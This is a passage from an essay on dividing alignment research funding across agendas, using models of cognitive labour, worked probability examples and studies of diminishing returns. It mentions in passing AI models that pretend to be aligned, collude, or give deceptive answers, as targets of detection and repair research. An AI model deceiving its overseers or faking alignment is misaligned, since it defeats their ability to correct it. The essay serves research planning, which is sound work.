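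These costs favour keeping the present division of money, whether concentrated or spread out. A funder should move experienced people only when the total expected gain exceeds the cost of the move. For smaller adjustments, it can follow Peirce's advice about new money and apply it to new recruits too. When it leaves an agenda, it should give researchers enough notice to find other support. Tham and colleagues found no effect on employment in laboratories with several grants, so a second funder can protect a team when the first changes its plans.

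## Agendas that pursue the same goal or depend on each other

The equimarginal rule assumes that the values of separate agendas can be added together, which is wrong when the agendas affect each other. If two agendas are different ways to reach the same goal, a second success may be worth little. In other cases, one agenda is nearly useless until the other succeeds, or one produces tools that make the other more productive.

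### When one success is enough

Suppose several agendas are each trying to build a reliable test for deception in AI models, and developers need only one such test. Agenda i has money xᵢ and succeeds with probability pᵢ(xᵢ). If the agendas succeed or fail independently, the funder should maximise the chance that at least one succeeds, which is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ(xᵢ)).

The Π means that we multiply together every agenda's chance of failure.

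For example, a funder might have enough money for two teams, which could work on agenda A or agenda B. Agenda A relies on an assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each A team has an independent 80 percent chance of success, and if it is false, every A team fails. Agenda B also relies on an assumption with a 50 percent chance of being true, but its teams succeed only 72 percent of the time when that assumption is true. A single team therefore has a 40 percent chance of success in A and a 36 percent chance in B.

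| Division | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one, separate assumptions | Chance of at least one, same assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams in A | 0.80 | 48% | 48% |
| One in each | 0.76 | 61.6% | 47.2% |
| Both teams in B | 0.72 | 46.1% | 46.1% |

If agendas A and B rely on separate assumptions, the funder should support one team in each, even though two A teams would produce more successes on average. Two A teams both fail if A's assumption is false, and if it is true, the second usually repeats what the first achieved. If A and B rely on the same assumption, funding B doesn't protect against that assumption being false, and the funder should support two teams in A.

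This is a third reason to spread funding, separate from risk aversion and from research getting harder. Like the argument from risk aversion, it depends on correlation, but it applies even to a funder who doesn't mind risk. Each team on agenda A adds the same 0.4 to the expected number of successes, and the second team is worth less only because nobody needs a second success.

The second team should sometimes work on B even if B is much weaker than A. A second team on A raises the chance of success by 8 percentage points. A team on B with an independent chance b of success adds 0.6b, because its success matters only when the first A team fails. This is more than 8 points if b is above about 13 percent. If the funder isn't sure whether A and B rely on the same assumption, it should still fund one team on each unless it is more than 94 percent confident that they do.

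However, independence alone doesn't justify spreading funding. Suppose neither agenda can be a dead end, and each extra dollar given to an agenda has the same small chance of producing the solution if earlier dollars have failed. Let A's chance of success with x million dollars be 1 − e^(−0.05x), and B's be 1 − e^(−0.04x). A funder with $20 million has a 63 percent chance of success if it gives everything to A, but only 59 percent if it splits the money equally.

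This happens because maximising the chance of at least one success is the same as maximising the sum of −ln(1 − pᵢ(xᵢ)). In this example the two terms are 0.05x and 0.04x. Both are straight lines and A's is steeper, so A should get the whole budget. The success probabilities themselves have diminishing returns, but they don't level off fast enough to justify splitting the budget. They would if, for example, there were some chance that A could never work, however much money it received.

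### Which alignment techniques fail together

A funder therefore needs to know whether agendas share their assumptions. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate why in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, using ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, so nine of the safeguards add no protection.

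They then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Training a model on human ratings, training it on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are three of the cheapest techniques, and they have nearly the same weaknesses. All three could fail, for example, if a model learns early to pretend to be aligned.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Debate could expose a model that pretends to be aligned, while representation engineering doesn't depend on AI systems refusing to collude. They say the combination would avoid almost all the failure modes. But by their own analysis, both could fail if a model generalises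 dangerously from its alignment training, and nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

They conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often. The example with A and B supports this, since a B team was worth funding even though its chance of success was a third of A's. But their comparison is theoretical, and a funder would need to know how likely each condition is.

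### Kitcher's model of two methods

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) presents the best-known model of how a scientific community should divide its people among rival methods. In its example, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance. If they all choose crystallography, nobody builds models, and the community may never find the structure.

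Kitcher thought science had benefited from people who resisted this reasoning. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that continents couldn't move, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on continental drift.

In the model, n researchers give method i a chance of success of

pᵢ(n) = cᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)),

where cᵢ is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed, so their chances can be added. With N researchers, the best number to assign to method 1, the better one, is

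n = (kN + ln c₁ − ln c₂)/2k.

Both methods should get researchers only if ln c₁ − ln c₂ is less than kN. Spreading is therefore best when there are many researchers, the methods respond quickly to effort, or their prospects are similar.

Suppose c₁ is 0.6, c₂ is 0.3 and k is 0.05. A community of up to 13 people should put everyone on method 1. A community of 40 should assign 27 to method 1 and 13 to method 2, which gives a 58.8 percent chance of success, compared with 51.9 percent if all 40 use method 1.

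Kitcher ruled out a double success to simplify the algebra, and said that the conclusions would be similar without this assumption. They are, but the best division is more lopsided, because a success with method 2 adds nothing when method 1 succeeds too. If the methods succeed independently, we replace each c in the formula with the odds c/(1 − c). The 40 researchers should then divide 33 to 7, and a community needs 26 people before anyone should use method 2.

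Kitcher also considers S-shaped curves, where a method needs a critical mass of researchers. Suppose each method needs 30 researchers to reach its full chance of success. A planner with 30 or fewer should put them all on the better method. With more than 30, the planner should assign some to the other method, since extra researchers can no longer help the first. With 60 or more, the planner can staff both fully.

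### How credit steers researchers

No planner assigns most scientists to projects, so Kitcher asks what happens if they each want to win a prize. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, a method becomes less attractive as more people use it. In the 40-person example, with no double successes, 37 prize-seekers end up using method 1 and 3 using method 2. The group's chance of finding the structure is then 54.7 percent, which is higher than if everyone had used method 1 but lower than under the best possible division. A group of 200 prize-seekers would do almost as well as one assigned by a planner, with an 88.8 percent chance compared with 89.4 percent.

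Researchers who seek prizes do worse if a method needs a critical mass. One person who leaves the popular method achieves nothing alone, so everyone may stay with it. Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory head to move a whole group to the neglected method. A funder could do the same with a grant large enough for a full team.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Michael Strevens (2003) applies this kind of model to the priority rule, the custom of giving credit to whoever makes a discovery first and little or none to those who make it later. He argues that the rule is especially good at allocating researchers efficiently when later successes add little benefit.

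Strevens compares the priority rule with a scheme that pays scientists according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. Under that scheme, 27 of the 40 researchers would choose the stronger method and 13 the weaker, because the next person would then contribute equally to either. If both methods can succeed, this puts too many people on the weaker method, since the best division is 33 to 7. The priority rule attracts more people to the stronger method, which shifts the division in the right direction when one success is enough.

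But one research programme can still attract far too many people despite the rule, and Strevens examines ways this can happen in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). Later discoverers also get more credit than the rule implies. Hill and Stein (2020) studied races to publish in structural biology and found that papers beaten to a result received only 20 percent fewer citations. Researchers have less reason to avoid a crowded line of work if they still get credit for coming second.

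Competition for credit can also make projects too similar. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin show that when society benefits only from the best result and the winner takes the whole reward, competing teams choose projects that are too highly correlated. Suppose one of two rival teams could switch to a less similar method that has the same chance of success but makes it 10 percentage points less likely that both teams succeed. The chance that at least one team succeeds then rises by 10 points. But if the teams are equally likely to win when both succeed, the team that switches raises its own chance of winning by only 5 points, and it pays the whole cost of switching.

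Strevens addresses a different question from Dasgupta and Maskin. The priority rule may divide people sensibly among existing programmes but give them too little reason to start a very different one. A funder can correct for this by paying the extra cost of an unusual approach. The funder doesn't have to be risk averse to do this, since Dasgupta and Maskin assume that society is risk neutral.

### Objections to Kitcher's model

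Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) object in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume scientists know too much. Scientists in these models know how many people are working on each project and how each project's chance of success depends on that number. They also choose from a fixed list of projects.

Muldoon and Weisberg tested the first two assumptions with 500 simulated scientists and two projects, one harder than the other. With full information, the scientists divided themselves in the best way, with most on the harder project. When they could see only nearby colleagues' choices, more of them chose the easier project, and when they could see very little, nobody worked on the harder one. When scientists instead had different beliefs about how easy the projects were, up to 12 percent ended up on the wrong project.

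These results count against the claim that scientists will divide themselves well without help. They matter less to a funder, who can find out roughly how many people work on each agenda and publish the figures. The smaller misallocations may also do little harm. If a planner in the 40-person example with no double successes underestimated method 2's prospects by half, the planner would assign 34 people to method 1 instead of 27, and the chance of success would fall from 58.8 to 56.8 percent. Leaving method 2 with nobody would reduce the chance much more.

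Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that a method has a true chance of success, such as 25 percent. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance supposedly released by burning, were never going to explain combustion correctly, so their real chance was zero. A funder can accept this and still use expected value, which requires only a reasonable estimate based on present evidence. Kitcher similarly defends the numbers as an idealised version of the rough judgements scientists already make about whether too many or too few people are working on a method.

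The fixed list of methods is harder to defend, since the most valuable agenda may be one that nobody has proposed yet. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* instead models scientists exploring an unknown landscape of possible approaches, with some working alone and others influenced by what colleagues have already tried. In such a model, one reason to spread people out is to discover the options.

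Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, use this objection to argue against central planning of AI research agents. A planner would have to know in advance which questions will be productive, and that knowledge is scattered among many researchers or doesn't exist. In their system of about 10,000 AI agents, a human announces a topic and a budget, the agents that lead labs propose projects or explain why they decline, and a panel of AI judges chooses. When the human asked for better ways to pretrain language models, the agents themselves proposed concentrating on building large models out of smaller trained ones. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared this system with a planner that has the same computing power. Still, an open call for proposals is a sensible way for any funder to add to its list.

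### Trying rival agendas one after another

If only one success is needed, a funder can try agendas in turn and stop when one works. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) discusses an example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961, in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to complete. A poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months.

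| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90M | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88M | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91M | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80M | 66 months |

Two simultaneous prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the air force from completing a poor design. Scherer adds an option Nelson didn't consider, building prototypes one at a time, and finds that it is the cheapest but slowest. The main advantage of parallel work over this option is therefore speed, and Scherer shows that the more valuable the result, the more approaches are worth funding at once. This suggests that an alignment funder who expects a short deadline should support more rival agendas at the same time.

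Running projects in successive batches can be better than running them all at once or one at a time. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5 percent chance of success, and the planner wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan starts with 6 projects and increases the number each period, to 17 in the last, stopping as soon as one works. An early success saves the cost of the larger later batches.

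The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, is an extreme case of parallel funding. In 1942 it supported five ways to produce the necessary material, each expected to cost about $100 million. The order of their apparent prospects changed several times. One of the two favourites of December 1941, separation by centrifuge, lost its production plant within a year. The other, gaseous diffusion, first looked like a rival to electromagnetic separation, but the two methods proved more useful in combination and were used together to make the material for the Hiroshima bomb.

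### Agendas that need each other

Two agendas are complements if progress in one makes progress in the other more valuable. Suppose tests can detect 80 percent of deceptive models, but repair methods work on only 10 percent of the models detected. Developers can then repair 8 percent of all deceptive models.

Suppose another grant would raise either figure by 10 percentage points. Better detection would increase the share of models fixed from 8 to 9 percent, while better repair would increase it to 16 percent. The grant should go to repair, even if detection has better researchers and plenty of good problems left. If each later grant also adds 10 points, the next six should go to repair as well.

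More detection work has little value here because repair lags behind. Once repair methods work on 80 percent of detected models, another 10 points of detection would let developers fix another 8 percent of models instead of 1 percent. A funder should therefore keep enough detection work going to be able to expand it later. Detection also has some value by itself, since developers can decide not to release a model they can't repair.

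A funder who judges complementary agendas separately can prevent both from starting. If nobody can yet detect or repair deceptive models, funding only detection or only repair fixes none of them. Funding both, so that 10 percent of deceptive models are detected and 10 percent of those are repaired, would fix 1 percent. The funder therefore has to evaluate the two grants together.

Correlation has the opposite effect on complementary agendas. Suppose the A team from the first example works on detection, the B team works on repair, and both must succeed. The chance that both succeed is 0.40 × 0.36, or 14.4 percent, if they rely on separate assumptions, and 28.8 percent if they rely on the same one. A risk-neutral funder should therefore prefer complementary agendas that succeed in the same conditions, even though it should prefer rival agendas that fail in different ones.

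Replication, which means repeating a study to check its result, complements nearly all research. Kitcher's model assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, but a funder with three supposed tests for deception may not know which works. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication because the credit goes to whoever is first. If researchers compete to announce new methods and few people check them, checking is the bottleneck, and the next grant may do the most good there.

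### Tools and knowledge that spill over

One agenda can also raise the returns to funding another by giving it useful tools or knowledge. The marginal value of money in the first agenda is then its direct effect plus whatever it adds to the output of other agendas.

Suppose the next $1 million would add 2 units of value if spent on A and 3 if spent on B. Spending it on A would also let A finish software that makes B's existing researchers 5 percent more productive. If B produces 40 units, the software adds another 2, and the money does more good in A. If B produces only 10 units, the software adds 0.5, and B should get the money. The value of a spillover depends on how much work there is to benefit from it, so funding for B can be a reason to fund A as well.

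Scherer found that the case for funding teams at the same time, rather than in turn, is stronger if they can learn from each other while they work than if they can learn only from finished projects. A funder can therefore strengthen the case for funding them at the same time by asking them to share code and early results.

Sometimes news of one team's success is enough for others to reproduce it. Dasgupta and Maskin cite an estimate, from a history of the transistor, that by the end of 1947 perhaps 25 organisations could have made one just from knowing it was possible. If alignment works like this, one team's success could quickly help the others, but it would also leave them less to contribute on the same problem.

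Supporters of almost any agenda can claim that it will help other agendas, and a funder who accepts every such claim will count the same benefits several times. Past use is better evidence than these claims, so the funder can ask which of the agenda's tools researchers on other agendas have already adopted, how much work those tools saved, and whether another grant would produce a new tool or only a slightly better version of an old one.

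## How to tell whether an agenda is saturated

A research agenda is saturated when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere because of the money and people the agenda already has. Let x be the agenda's present funding, V′(x) the value of the next dollar spent on it, and m the value of that dollar in the best alternative. The agenda is saturated when V′(x) is below m but would be above m if the agenda were smaller.

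Diminishing returns alone aren't enough. An agenda's returns may have been falling for years while its next dollar is still the best one available.

### Three situations that look like saturation

Suppose four agendas each receive $50 million a year, and in all four the next dollar is worth less than it would be elsewhere. Suppose also that marginal value falls with funding in the same proportion for each agenda.

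| Agenda | Value of the first dollars, per $1M | Value of the next dollars, per $1M | Best alternative, per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Never promising | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Waiting for a missing tool | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Overtaken by a cheaper method | 18 | 3 | 20 |

The saturated agenda is the only one that should keep any of its budget. On the curve behind these figures, w/(10 + x), its marginal value is 2 when it has $20 million, so the funder should leave it that amount and move the other $30 million.

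The agenda that was never promising should get nothing. The agenda that is waiting for a tool should get nothing for now, but if the tool would make its researchers ten times as productive, the next million would be worth 3 units instead of 0.3, and the funder should consider paying for the tool. The overtaken agenda was a good use of money until someone found a method that yields 20 units per million. Its researchers may still be the right people to use the new method, since they already know the problem.

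One way to tell whether an agenda is saturated is to consider whether its next grant would be competitive if the agenda had only a quarter of its present funding. If it would be, the agenda is saturated. If not, the low returns have another cause. The answer isn't always obvious in practice. Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, for example, could mean that too many people were working on them, or that simpler methods do the same job at lower cost.

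### Output against input

The most direct measurement compares an agenda's output with its staff or budget as it grows. A common choice is the power law from the earlier comparison of curves, written here as

y = A·x^β,

where y is output, x is input and A sets the scale. The exponent β is called the elasticity, and it is roughly the percentage by which output rises when input rises by 1 percent. Taking logarithms gives

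ln y = ln A + β ln x,

so β is the slope of a straight line through the data on logarithmic axes.

The slope of the original curve is Aβx^(β−1), which equals β × (y/x), so the marginal unit yields β times the average. If doubling an agenda's staff raises its output by 25 percent, then 2^β = 1.25 and β is 0.32, so one more person adds about a third as much as the average person produces.

Suppose an agenda grows from 40 to 80 researchers and its yearly output rises from 80 to 100 useful results. The average researcher now produces 1.25 results a year, but one more researcher would add only about 0.4. Whether the agenda is saturated depends on what that researcher could do elsewhere. If the best alternative is an agenda where the same person would add 0.3 equally useful results, the crowded agenda is still the better place for them.

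The estimate is wrong if something else also affected output while the agenda grew. If better software would have raised output by 20 percent anyway, the 40 extra researchers added only about 4 percent, and β is 0.06 instead of 0.32.

β can also fall as an agenda grows. On the logarithmic curve with a finite starting slope, ln(1 + x/s), it is 0.72 when spending equals s, 0.38 at ten times s and 0.21 at a hundred times s. A funder who measures β in an agenda's early years and assumes it will stay the same will overestimate later returns.

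### What studies of science funding found

Researchers have fitted this curve to individual scientists many times. In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) compared the grants that 12,720 academic researchers in Québec received from 1998 to 2012 with the papers each published from 2000 to 2013. They estimated β from the whole sample, then again after using a statistical rule to remove the people who most influenced the result. A paper is "top-cited" here if it is among the 10 percent most cited in its speciality.

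| Field | β for papers, everyone | β for papers, without outliers | β for top-cited papers, everyone | β for top-cited papers, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| Social sciences | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Returns diminish steeply in every field when all researchers are included. But in natural sciences and engineering, removing 60 of the 3,142 researchers makes returns nearly constant for papers and increasing for top-cited papers.

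It isn't clear which version to believe. The outliers include the 20 best-funded people in each field, who are the most relevant to what happens at high levels of funding. In natural sciences and engineering, these 20 had about 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published about five times as many papers. But many of them were deans or heads of department, so colleagues named on the same grants may have done much of the work. The result may also depend on how the fit treats the roughly one-fifth of all researchers who had no grants, since zero has no logarithm.

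Mongeon and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. They recommend smaller grants to more people, but add that more papers and citations don't necessarily mean more benefit to society. They also cite a study of 720 American bioscientists by Nag and colleagues, in which a 10 percent larger budget went with 7.5 percent more articles. That elasticity of about 0.75 is well above most of the estimates by Mongeon and colleagues.

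Most studies in the wider literature find that returns diminish. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 24 of which had data on funding size and performance. Nineteen of those 24 looked at grant size, and 17 of them found that larger grants brought no benefit, worse performance, or gains that levelled off or diminished above some threshold. The other two found that larger grants were associated with better results, but didn't check whether the gains shrank at higher amounts.

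The thresholds vary widely. At one of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), output per laboratory rose only modestly with funding above about $250,000 to $300,000 and fell above $750,000. At another, returns to basic research diminished only when grants exceeded about $4.5 million. Ten of the 24 studies also rely on simple correlations, which are hard to interpret because funders don't award large grants at random. A correlation overstates the effect of funding if the best scientists get the most money, but may understate it if large grants are partly a reward for past work.

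Sudden changes in a budget offer a better test. Lerchenmueller's working paper *Does more money lead to more innovation?* (2018) used the expansion of the NIH budget from $23 billion to $39 billion, adjusted for inflation, between 1998 and 2003. It matched scientists who received their first major NIH grant just before the expansion (1995 to 1997) or towards its end (2001 to 2003) with scientists who had similar publication records but no such grant yet. It then compared how much difference the grant made in each period.

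In the five years after their grants, the later recipients published 14 percent fewer papers than we would expect from the earlier group and the matched scientists. Those papers received 16 percent fewer citations and scored 9 percent lower on a measure of novelty based on new combinations of keywords. The decline was 1.7 to 3 times as large among the top fifth of scientists as among the rest. Lerchenmueller argues that strong scientists take fewer risks when money is easier to get, because they can win it with safe projects.

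A weakness of this explanation is that competition was growing again during many of the later group's five years. By 2007, applications had risen so much that an applicant's chance of success was back to its level before the expansion.

A fall in output per scientist also doesn't mean that the extra money was wasted. The number of first-time grants rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,000 a year. If 2,000 recipients each published 14 percent less than earlier recipients, together they would produce as much as 1,720 earlier recipients. Total output would rise by 43 percent, and each extra grant would add about 65 percent as much as an average grant did before. This estimate is rough because the recipients would have published something without the grants.

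### Why results per laboratory don't carry over to an agenda

A funder can double an agenda's budget by doubling every grant or by funding twice as many laboratories. If each laboratory's output has an elasticity of 0.32 with respect to its funding, doubling every grant raises total output by 25 percent. Doubling the number of laboratories could raise it by 100 percent if the new laboratories are as good as the existing ones and make different discoveries. Studies of grant size provide evidence about the first option but very little about the second.

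Conversely, an agenda can be saturated even when every laboratory in it is small and efficient, if all of them are working on the same few remaining problems.

Some evidence suggests that whether returns diminish depends on the level at which they are measured. Studies of individual scientists usually find diminishing returns, but Mongeon and colleagues mention a study of American universities from around 1980 in which papers rose roughly in proportion to research spending in 11 fields. Aagaard and colleagues excluded studies of whole disciplines and subdisciplines from their review. Their findings therefore give funders a reason to prefer moderate grants within an agenda, but don't show when to leave that agenda.

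### The best unfunded proposals

A funder can judge the value of additional funding directly by looking at which proposals it would have funded with slightly more money. If the best rejected proposals in agenda A are nearly as good as the accepted ones, A can absorb more money. If A's best rejected proposals are worse than B's, the next grant should go to B, even if A's accepted proposals are better than B's.

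American heart research offers a test of how much worse proposals are just below the funding cutoff. In 2009 the NIH institute that funds it made 458 grants to proposals that met its usual cutoff, and economic stimulus money let it fund another 165 further down its list. Danthi and colleagues, in a study included in Aagaard and colleagues' review, found that the two groups had similar citation impact per million dollars after adjusting for other differences. The stimulus grants were smaller, with a median of $1.03 million against $1.87 million, which may have raised their impact per dollar. Still, the result suggests the institute could have spent more on heart research without a noticeable drop in returns.

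Funders already have the data for this method, but they only see the proposals people chose to write. If a funder has announced that it wants fewer proposals on sparse autoencoders, people with good ideas about them may not apply, and the agenda will look more saturated than it is. A fashionable agenda can look less saturated than it is. If 200 people apply for 20 grants, the twenty-first proposal may look excellent even if it would repeat what the first 20 will do. Reviewers who grade each proposal separately will miss this overlap. They should instead assume that the accepted projects have already succeeded and ask what the next one would add.

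### Asking experts about the margin

Experts asked about an agenda tend to say how important it is, which is a judgment of its total value. To learn its marginal value, a funder has to ask about a specific change, such as whether five more researchers of ordinary ability would contribute more to control or to sparse coding next year, given the people already working on each.

A funder can also ask a team what it would drop if it lost a fifth of its budget and what it would add if it gained a fifth. If the team would drop a project worth 6 units per million dollars and add one worth 2, returns are falling steeply around its current budget, which an average over all its projects wouldn't show. Often only the team knows which projects it would drop or add, but others should help judge what they are worth.

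A funder learns more by asking experts separately for numerical estimates than by asking a panel to agree on a ranking, because separate estimates show how far the experts differ. If ten experts estimate the ratio of agenda A's marginal value to agenda B's and their answers run from 0.2 to 5, nobody knows the ratio, and the funder shouldn't treat the midpoint as a measurement.

### Progress on outside tasks

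Agendas usually have their own measures of success. For example, a team that builds sparse autoencoders can measure how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations, but this accuracy may keep improving long after further gains have stopped helping anyone detect deception. A better test is progress on a task that people outside the agenda chose because they need it done.

Suppose the task is to catch deceptive answers, and that an agenda's best monitor improves as follows.

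| Year | Researchers | Improvement in answers caught | Improvement per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 points | 0.5 |
| Second | 40 | 8 points | 0.2 |
| Third | 80 | 4 points | 0.05 |

Progress per researcher has fallen tenfold in two years. Some of the fall may come from counting catches instead of misses, as in the earlier monitor example, so a funder should check both counts or use a harder set of answers.

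The task also helps to distinguish saturation from being overtaken. If a simple method matches the agenda's best monitor after a week's work by one person, the agenda's problem is competition from other methods, which a smaller budget wouldn't fix. For a fair comparison, both methods should get similar amounts of data, computing power and tuning. If every method fails at the task, including those from well-funded rival agendas, the field may lack a tool that all of the methods need.

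### The share of findings that repeat earlier ones

As an agenda runs short of new things to find, researchers will probably rediscover known results more often. Statisticians can estimate how likely the next finding is to be new using the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Ecologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed, but it has no track record for judging research agendas.

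Suppose teams have reported n findings in total, and n₁ of these are findings that only one team has reported. The estimated chance that the next report will contain something new is

n₁/n.

To see why, imagine taking one report at random from the pile. Its finding would be new to someone who had read all the others only if no other report contained it, which is true of n₁ of the n reports.

For example, suppose 100 reports contain 30 findings that appear once, 15 that appear twice and 10 that appear four times. That is 55 different findings, an average of 0.55 per report, but the next report has only a 30 percent chance of containing a new one. Dividing 0.30 by 0.55 gives the elasticity β for distinct findings, about 0.545, which we can calculate without knowing the agenda's earlier size.

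The estimate assumes that teams draw independently from the same pool of possible findings. But researchers avoid repeating published work, and those whose result someone else publishes first may never publish their own, so the literature contains too few repeats and makes the agenda look less saturated than it is. Papers that different teams submit to the same conference are a better sample, because the teams mostly didn't know about each other. Records of AI agents that worked on the same problem without communicating are also a better sample.

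Someone also has to judge when two findings count as the same, and a new finding may be trivial. Deliberate replications should be left out, since they repeat earlier work by design and are often valuable. A sudden rise in the share of new findings could mean that a new tool has made more problems solvable, in which case older data are no longer a good guide.

### Staff counts by agenda

The most detailed head counts for alignment come from the survey by Arb Research, which covers work up to the end of November 2025. It gives a range of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most agendas and a list of selected papers and posts. The table shows ten of the agendas.

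| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | 33 |
| Attacking models to find their faults | 100 or more | 57 |
| Filters and monitors for deployed models | 100 or more | 6 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring the concepts a model represents | 50–100 | 11 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | 17 |
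| Control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 2–20 | 4 |
| Scientist AI, which would predict but not act | 1–10 | 2 |

The ranges are wide, and we can't add them up because one person may appear under several agendas. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* avoids double counting by assigning each organisation to a single category. It estimates about 120 FTEs in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 11 in control. But this method puts all 40 people it lists at Anthropic under interpretability, and it describes its figures as intuitive guesses based on team pages and published work. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years keep being revised upwards, and suggested that the present total might be 50 to 100 percent too low.

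We couldn't identify saturated agendas even from perfect head counts, because a head count gives only a position on the horizontal axis of the returns curve, and we need the slope there. Suppose two agendas each have 75 people who together produce 60 useful results a year, so they look identical in any table of staff and output. If β is 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other, the next person adds 0.72 results a year in the first and 0.16 in the second.

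Dividing outputs by staff doesn't help, because it gives an average rather than a marginal return, and the average is often misleading. At the midpoints of the survey's ranges, sparse coding has about nine times as many listed outputs per person as pragmatic interpretability, probably partly because the survey lists much applied interpretability work under other headings, such as lie detection. *Sparse Coding*, the survey's page on that agenda, lists one paper as both an output and a critique. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher, is an author of about a dozen of the papers on that page, so output may depend on a few mentors at least as much as on the total number of people.

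To estimate a slope, we need to measure the same agenda in the same way at two or more sizes. We can't do this with the survey yet. It had about 300 links in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the increase was partly due to its compilers searching harder. They estimate that the field grew by around 20 percent a year. Taken at face value, those figures would give a β of more than 5, as if 20 percent more people had produced 167 percent more research. The compilers also changed the list of agendas between the two years.

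Errors in the head counts also affect the estimate of β. If an agenda's output rose by 25 percent while its staff grew from 60 to 90, β is 0.55. A funder who believed that the staff had grown from 50 to 100 would calculate 0.32. Random errors in measuring staff usually push the fitted β towards zero, so poor data tend to make agendas look more saturated than they are. Head counts also leave out AI agents, which now do part of the research, so an agenda's effective workforce could double without any change in its head count.

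### Lags, proxies and incentives

An agenda that is growing quickly can look saturated because its newcomers haven't finished anything yet. Suppose an agenda doubles from 40 to 80 people in January and the newcomers need a year to produce results. Output barely changes that year, which suggests a β near zero. The next year, output may double while staff stays the same.

If an agenda has grown by the same percentage every year, the lag doesn't bias the estimate of β, because last year's staff is always the same fraction of this year's. The lag does bias the estimate when growth speeds up or stops, and growth in alignment funding has recently sped up a great deal. A funder should compare output with staff one and two years earlier to see whether the estimate changes, and use a longer lag for citations. A declining agenda has the opposite bias, because papers from its best years keep appearing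 after people have left.

The choice of output measure also matters, as it did in the tests of Rescher's law. Most studies in the review by Aagaard and colleagues counted papers or citations, and even these standard measures can be misread. Mongeon and colleagues also fitted β to the average number of citations per paper and got 0.30 for natural sciences and engineering. They treated this as a sign of diminishing returns because it is below 1. But for an average, any figure above zero means that better-funded researchers' papers were cited more on average. The elasticity of total citations is the sum of this 0.30 and the 0.32 for the number of papers, or about 0.6, so returns still diminish, but much more slowly than they would at 0.30 or 0.32.

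For alignment, counting papers may be less useful than counting the developers who use a method, the faults it found that other methods missed, or the researchers outside the agenda who adopted its tools. These counts will be noisy because they are small, but an increase in them is better evidence of progress than an increase in papers.

Nearly everyone who knows enough to judge whether an agenda is saturated has something to gain from the answer. People who work on it want it to continue, and its critics often work on a rival agenda that competes for the same grants. Institutions sometimes judge researchers by how much grant money they win, as Mongeon and colleagues point out, which encourages researchers to apply for more than they need. A funder's staff may be reluctant to conclude that their earlier grants gave the agenda too much money.

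Evidence deserves more weight when it goes against the interests of whoever provides it. If a team stops working on a method it helped develop and explains why, its criticism is more informative than the same criticism from a competitor. It isn't conclusive, because the team may have found something more exciting or may want to justify its change of direction. Funders can also ask researchers to predict, before the grant begins, what they will achieve on an outside task, because a record of missed predictions is harder to explain away than a general sense of disappointment.

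### A procedure for funders

No single measurement is reliable enough to settle the matter, but several together may be. A funder who suspects that an agenda is saturated could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the agenda's borders, and name the best alternative use of the money. Without an alternative, there is nothing to compare the agenda's marginal value with.
2. Rule out the look-alikes. Compare the agenda's methods with simple ones on an outside task, and ask its researchers which missing tool would help them most. Then ask whether the agenda would deserve money if it were a quarter of its size.
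3. Collect at least three years of staff, spending and output figures, using the same definitions each year. Estimate β with different lags and output measures, and keep the whole range of answers.
4. Ask the main teams what they would drop or add if their budgets changed by a fifth. Have outside reviewers compare those projects with the best unfunded proposals from the alternative.
5. If most of the evidence points to saturation, stop increasing the agenda's budget before cutting it, and give new money to the alternative. Set a date to check whether the agenda's output has suffered.

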